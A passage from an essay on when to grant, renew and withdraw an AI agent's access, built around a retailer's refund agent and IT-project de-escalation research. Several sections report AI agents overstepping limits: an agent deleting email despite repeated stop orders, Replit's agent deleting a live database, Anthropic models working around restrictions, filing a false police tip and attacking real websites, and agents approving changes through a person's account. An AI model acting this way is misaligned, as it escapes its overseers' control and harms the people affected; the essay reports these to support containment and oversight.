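| 152 students in Hong Kong | 54 | 44 |

In all four experiments, people were more willing to continue when the project would otherwise have ended. The combined difference between the two ways of presenting the choice was 0.37 standard deviations, a weak to moderate effect. Feldman and Wong measured the preference for acting separately in three of the experiments, and participants generally thought it better to act than not to.

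They suggest that bad news makes people feel they should do something, so some will renew if that is the only action available. In a separate test, people were much less inclined to act after good news. Taken at face value, these results mean that an end date would work least well after an agent had done badly, when the firm needed it most.

The evidence is too limited to justify abandoning end dates. All four experiments used the same story, and no real money was at stake. Feldman and Wong ask for tests in other situations before anyone draws strong conclusions. Participants also had to answer, but a busy manager can leave a renewal request unopened.

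That difference may largely resolve the conflict. When nobody is paying attention, the default applies, and forgotten access such as the mailing list key expires. When a manager reviews bad results, the wish to act could lead them to renew access. In Baumer's experiment, the "remove" default led people to keep less, but those reviewers were not responding to a failure.

The retailer can allow for both possibilities by giving managers an alternative to renewing. After a bad month, the form could let them sign for either "renew for two months" or "return these claims to staff and investigate the errors". If nobody signs, the grant still lapses. The withdrawal condition should also take priority over any renewal.

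This design is untested for agents. It might not remove the bias, because Feldman and Wong did not try a version in which both choices required action. A company with many agents could test this by giving end dates to a random half of its access grants, then checking a year later how much access remained in each half and how much of it was still needed.

### A renewal schedule for the refund agent

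The retailer's schedule could depend on how much harm each grant might do and how soon evidence about it will arrive. Suppose the trial of larger refunds starts on October 1:

| Grant | End date | What happens if nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages and orders, draft replies | Next September 30 | Staff write the replies |
| Refund up to $50 without approval | February 28, then every six months | A person approves each refund |
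| Refund up to $150, with a cap of $5,000 a month on refunds above $50 | November 30 | Staff decide claims above $50 |
| Export the mailing list | The end of each task | The agent has no access to the list |

The trial lasts two months because some errors take weeks to appear. By late November, the reviewer will know about most of the bad refunds from October, and the retailer will have risked at most $10,000 on the larger claims. The February date comes after the rush of Christmas returns and just before another manager takes over responsibility for the agent in March. That manager could make the February decision, since they will have to deal with the results.

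Each renewal should answer these questions in writing, on a page or so:

- Has the agent used this access since the last renewal, and what for?
- How many errors have staff found, and has enough time passed for most of them to appear?
- How much could the agent pay out in a month with all its grants, and how does that compare with what the retailer first allowed?
- Have the agent's model, instructions, tools or workload changed?
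- Would the retailer grant this access today if it had spent nothing on the agent so far?
- Who will do the work if the grant ends?

During the trial, the answer to the third question is $155,000 a month, compared with nothing in January. If the sponsor can't answer one of the questions, the grant should lapse until they can.

A renewal should keep or narrow a grant, but not widen it. Otherwise the sponsor could use every end date to ask for more. If the larger refunds average $100, the monthly cap allows about 50 of them, and 50 correct refunds would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. That record might be enough to continue the trial at $150, but a request for $300 should require a separate decision with its own evidence.

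The retailer also has to make sure that a person actually decides whether to renew access. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined approval records at a financial technology start-up where coding agents worked through its author's own account. While changes required approval, agents submitted every approval that account gave. The records showed which account had approved each change, but not who had made the decision. Renewals should therefore require an account that no agent can use.

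Since gate meetings so often fall through, the retailer should name a deputy who can decide if the reviewer is away. It could schedule the decision for November 20, which leaves ten days to arrange cover for the busiest weeks of the year. If neither the reviewer nor the deputy signs by November 30, then on the morning of December 1 staff go back to deciding every claim above $50.

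## Taking authority back after something goes wrong

After a serious mistake, a firm has to remove access that it still relies on, often before anyone understands what happened and without the months of notice that an end date gives. The closest research is on troubled IT projects, and there is little of it. *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports that a search in 1999 found only 12 empirical studies of de-escalation, most of them laboratory experiments.

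An unfinished project that is failing usually isn't doing any work yet, but the retailer's failing agent pays 3,000 refunds a month, and someone else has to handle them if it stops.

### Who turns troubled projects around

Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors about troubled projects. They asked about 12 factors that earlier research had linked to de-escalation, and seven marked the point where a project began to change course. By then, people were more aware of the problems, tolerated failure less, had clearer criteria for success and had stated their limits publicly. They also evaluated the project more often, paid more attention to its results, and were more likely to have different people approve and evaluate it.

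No factor worked every time. In most cases, someone such as a senior manager, internal auditor or outside consultant triggered the change. The firm then managed its existing resources better or changed how much it committed.

These findings are consistent with the case for withdrawal conditions, regular reviews and independent decision-makers, but they rely on auditors' memories. The auditors knew how each project had turned out, and they may have remembered auditors' contributions better than other people's. Greater awareness of problems may also be part of changing course rather than a cause of it. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) drew its sample from 75 auditors who had volunteered for a follow-up study.

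The same interviews suggest that bad news often doesn't reach anyone who can act. One auditor said that telling an executive vice president to end a favorite project would be "career suicide". Another had seen senior managers ignore many reports in which a head of audit recommended killing a system. At the retailer, the first person to notice a wrong refund will probably be a junior support worker, who should be able to report it to the finance manager without going through the sponsor. *De-Escalating IT Projects* mentions organizations that reserve project review meetings for bad news, so that everyone there is expected to raise problems.

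Researchers disagree about whether the original sponsor helps. Mähring and colleagues describe case studies by Royer in which project champions tried to discredit anyone who suggested stopping. In a case studied by Pan and colleagues, however, the champion was crucial in getting others to accept a new course. One possible explanation is that sponsors will lead efforts to fix a project but resist ending it. The retailer's sponsor might therefore be the best person to correct the agent's instructions but a poor choice to decide whether the agent keeps its access.

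### How Denver gave up its baggage system

*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) describes four phases of de-escalation, based on a study of the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport. People recognize the problem, re-examine the course they chose, search for an alternative, and carry out an exit.

Denver took about four years to get through the first phase. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995) records that two consultants warned the city in 1990 that it did not have time to build an automated system for the whole airport by October 1993, the planned opening date. The city chose ordinary tugs and carts. It reversed that decision in July 1991, after baggage experts at two airlines said the automated system was feasible, and signed a contract for $195.6 million in May 1992. (Other accounts give slightly lower figures.)

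The city then postponed the opening three times. In the spring of 1994 it invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags, and they saw piles of clothes under the tracks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely, but at first he still insisted that the baggage system had to work before the airport could open.

The second phase began in May 1994, when the city hired Logplan, a consulting firm that specialized in baggage systems. By then the delay had become very expensive, because Denver was running its old airport while repaying the debt on the new one. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) put the deficit at $18 million to $19 million a month. It estimated that the delay would cost about $360 million in total by the end of February 1995, or roughly $850,000 a day from the start of 1994. These costs helped shift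 the focus from making the baggage system work to opening the airport.

Logplan advised the city to test the automated system in smaller parts and build a conventional one in the meantime. The city agreed that summer. The conventional system cost an estimated $63 million, less than four months of deficits.

Switching to carts was harder than Webb expected. United Airlines had worked hard on an automated system for its own concourse and thought that carts could take up to 50 minutes to reach its farthest gates. United tried to block the change, so Webb had to negotiate. Under a settlement in September 1994, United kept a simplified automated system that ran at less than half the planned speed, and the other concourses got carts. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. By then, the cost of the automated system had grown to more than $290 million.

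City officials called the carts a temporary backup, which let them change course without admitting that the original decision had been a mistake. That probably made it easier to back out, but United kept using its part of the failed system for ten years despite regular breakdowns. The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005) reports that United decided to switch it off to save $1 million a month in maintenance. United had first tried using workers for transfer baggage over a summer, and the number of mishandled bags fell sharply.

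The four phases come from this one case. The same two researchers later found that the phases also fit Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's failed attempt to computerize the transfer of shares and payment after a trade. Neither case shows that going through the phases causes a recovery, since the researchers did not compare these projects with ones that never recovered. In both cases, people could also fall back on an older way of doing the work, which a firm that has handed a job to an agent may no longer have.

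### The same steps for an agent

An agent can make hundreds of mistakes in the time it takes to hire a consultant, so a firm should contain the agent before trying to understand the problem. *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects* (Keil, 2019) similarly recommends freezing a drifting project, having a small team reassess it, and then clearly deciding whether to continue or stop.

The firm should contain the agent by restricting its credentials, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she had told it three times to stop. The retailer's withdrawal condition restricts the agent by requiring approval for every refund again. Staff should also check whether the agent can still reach the money another way, such as through a copied key or a second agent that pays refunds on request. They should save the logs before deleting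 any accounts, since the logs may be the only record of what the agent did.

The retailer then has to find out how widespread the errors are. Customers who were refunded too little will complain, but those who were refunded too much may not. The retailer should therefore recheck every refund that resembles the known errors, plus a random sample of the rest.

Whether a firm should narrow an agent's access or end it depends mainly on whether the firm can identify the cause of the failure and block it without relying on the agent to follow instructions. Replit did this after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, by separating development databases from live ones. If nobody can explain the failure, ending the access is safer. Keil lists signs that people are treating symptoms, such as describing each problem as isolated or fixing one problem only for another to appear. A firm that finds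 a new reason for each month's errors probably hasn't found the cause.

Finally, someone has to take over the agent's work. Denver had about five months to build a replacement while the new airport stood idle. The retailer can prepare by keeping written instructions for refunds and having staff process refunds without the agent for one day each quarter. This would also show how many people the job requires.

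### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It did so even though it called the impact minimal. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, says that in most cases the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

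Even a well-designed withdrawal condition has no effect until someone notices the error, and at least one of these actions took two months to be detected and reported. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

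Anthropic had also disclosed more serious incidents that summer, in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a company's website in four separate runs. As the article's title suggests, Anthropic had to search a huge number of transcripts to find out what had happened.

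In response to the summer's incidents, Anthropic added monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent tests and found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

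The October suspension removed access to the live internet. That is a reasonable first step while a company works out which of its tests are safe, but it also stops tests that have caused no trouble. The company may also learn less from offline tests about how a model will behave when customers let it browse. The suspension covered only evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use.

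It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored any of this access. A cautious approach would be to restore it one evaluation at a time, starting with those that only need to read web pages. Anthropic had an easier decision than most firms would, because no customers were waiting for the evaluations to finish.

### What makes access hard to take back

By the time something goes wrong, a firm may have reorganized its work around the agent. Suppose the retailer now promises refunds within minutes and has moved two support staff to other jobs. If it handles 3,000 refunds a month and a person spends two minutes approving each one the agent has prepared, the work takes 100 hours a month. If a person instead decides each refund from scratch in six minutes, it takes 300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Managers with nobody to do that work will be tempted to conclude that the agent is safe.

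The remaining staff may also be out of practice. Anyone hired since June has never decided a small refund, and longer-serving staff may not know the current returns policy well. They will be slow and make mistakes at first, which could make the agent look better than it is.

If the agent still shares the warehouse's account on the order system, disabling that account stops the warehouse too. Changing the password would lock out the agent, but also any other program that had stored the old one. The retailer can avoid this only by giving the agent its own account before anything goes wrong.

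The reputations of the sponsor and the people who approved the agent can also delay withdrawal. The end of Taurus shows how much work it can take to overcome this. Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in 1989 and says he doubted the project from the start. Colleagues told him it was in good hands, and he left it alone for about three years. He had not started Taurus, so being new to a decision isn't enough to make someone act.

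In late 1992 Rawlins refused to provide more staff or money and commissioned an outside review, which found that the system needed another three years. He then asked the consulting firm that had been overseeing the project to examine it too, because he expected the board to trust that firm over him. He also checked that the exchange could manage with its old system and offered to take the blame. The board canceled Taurus in March 1993, after spending more than £80 million, and Rawlins resigned the same day. Much of this is Rawlins's own account, and he says he had planned to leave that year anyway.

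No one at the retailer should have to resign over a refund agent. The retailer's promise not to hold a failed trial against the sponsor should help, and the finance manager, who approved the limit, could also take some of the responsibility. Mähring and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were readier to abandon a failing project when colleagues, and especially superiors, took on some of the blame or reassured them. This worked only when sunk costs were not too high, which is a reason to act early.

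### Withdrawing too much

A firm can also take authority back too soon. In 1987 the management researcher Michael Bowen argued that much of what researchers called escalation was a dilemma rather than an error, because the feedback people had received was too ambiguous to show that they should stop. Mähring and colleagues likewise note that a firm may not know until afterwards whether a project was doomed.

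In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov (2009) doubt that irrational judgment explains every case of escalation, since up to 40% of IT projects show some. They argue that continuing after bad news can be worthwhile if it gives the firm useful information or keeps open the chance to change direction later, which economists call a real option. Aggressive efforts to stop escalation could therefore end some good projects.

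An agent with no access produces no new evidence, which is a strong argument for narrowing its access before ending it. If the retailer's agent keeps preparing refunds for people to approve, staff can see whether its mistakes have stopped, and a wrong refund goes out only if the approver misses it too. But a sponsor could use the same argument to justify almost anything, since there is always more to learn. Anyone who makes this argument should say what they expect to find out, by when, and how much it will cost.

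Firms are probably most likely to withdraw too much authority after a vivid failure. One screenshot of an absurd refund is easier to remember than 3,000 correct ones, and people become less willing to give an agent permissions after seeing it make a mistake. Concern for reputation often keeps failing projects going, but it can also lead managers to withdraw too much. Once a failure is public, a manager may find it safer to switch everything off, because nobody will blame them for refunds the agent no longer pays.

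A sensible rule is to remove the access involved in the failure, along with any other access that the same cause could affect.

### The refund agent after a bad October

The retailer starts its trial of larger refunds on October 1. On November 12, staff confirm an eighth error among the small refunds the agent paid in October. That meets the withdrawal condition, so from the next working day a person has to approve every refund.

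The same week, a customer posts a screenshot of a $150 refund that the agent paid him for a jacket, next to a photo of himself wearing it. Two directors want to switch the agent off completely. One wrong refund of this size doesn't reach the retailer's limit for larger claims, but anyone can now copy the customer's message. So the finance manager ends the trial early, and staff go back to deciding every claim above $50. The agent still drafts replies, because staff check each draft before sending it and neither problem involved the drafts.

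By the end of November, staff have rechecked all 3,000 small refunds from October and found 11 errors. An agent with the acceptable error rate of 0.1% would make 11 or more errors in only about 3 months out of 10,000, so this is unlikely to be bad luck. Nine of the errors were in refunds for sale items. The retailer had changed its returns policy for sale items on October 5, but the agent was still applying the old one.

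The sponsor asks for an exception. The retailer's written list of exceptions covers only faults in the order system, so the approvals continue while the finance manager looks into the explanation. The explanation is plausible because the other 2,700 or so refunds contained only two errors, which is within the acceptable rate. But someone who wants access back can often find a category that happens to contain most of the errors. Staff therefore correct the agent's instructions and retest it on the nine claims and 100 other sale-item claims they have already settled, and it gets them all right.

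The finance manager now has four main options for refunds of up to $50:

| Option | Staff time per month | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent pay them all again | None | The correction doesn't cover every kind of sale item |
| Let it pay all except sale items | 10 hours | Another cause, still undiscovered, affects other refunds |
| Keep approving every refund | 100 hours | Approvers get used to the requests and stop reading them |
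| Have staff decide every refund | 300 hours | Customers wait longer, and the retailer learns nothing more about the agent |

The 11 errors cost the retailer at most $550. If staff time costs $25 an hour, approving every refund costs $2,500 a month. That was worth paying while nobody knew the cause or how far the problem had spread, but it would be hard to justify for long once they knew.

The finance manager chooses the second option. The agent can pay refunds on sale items again once staff have approved 299 of them in a row without finding an error, which would rule out an error rate above 1%. At about 300 a month, that will take until early January. If the agent reaches the limit of eight again for some new reason, the manager will require approval for every refund, and another explanation won't be enough to restore the agent's access. In October, nobody was responsible for checking the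 agent's instructions when the returns policy changed, so the retailer also makes the sponsor responsible for checking them after every change.
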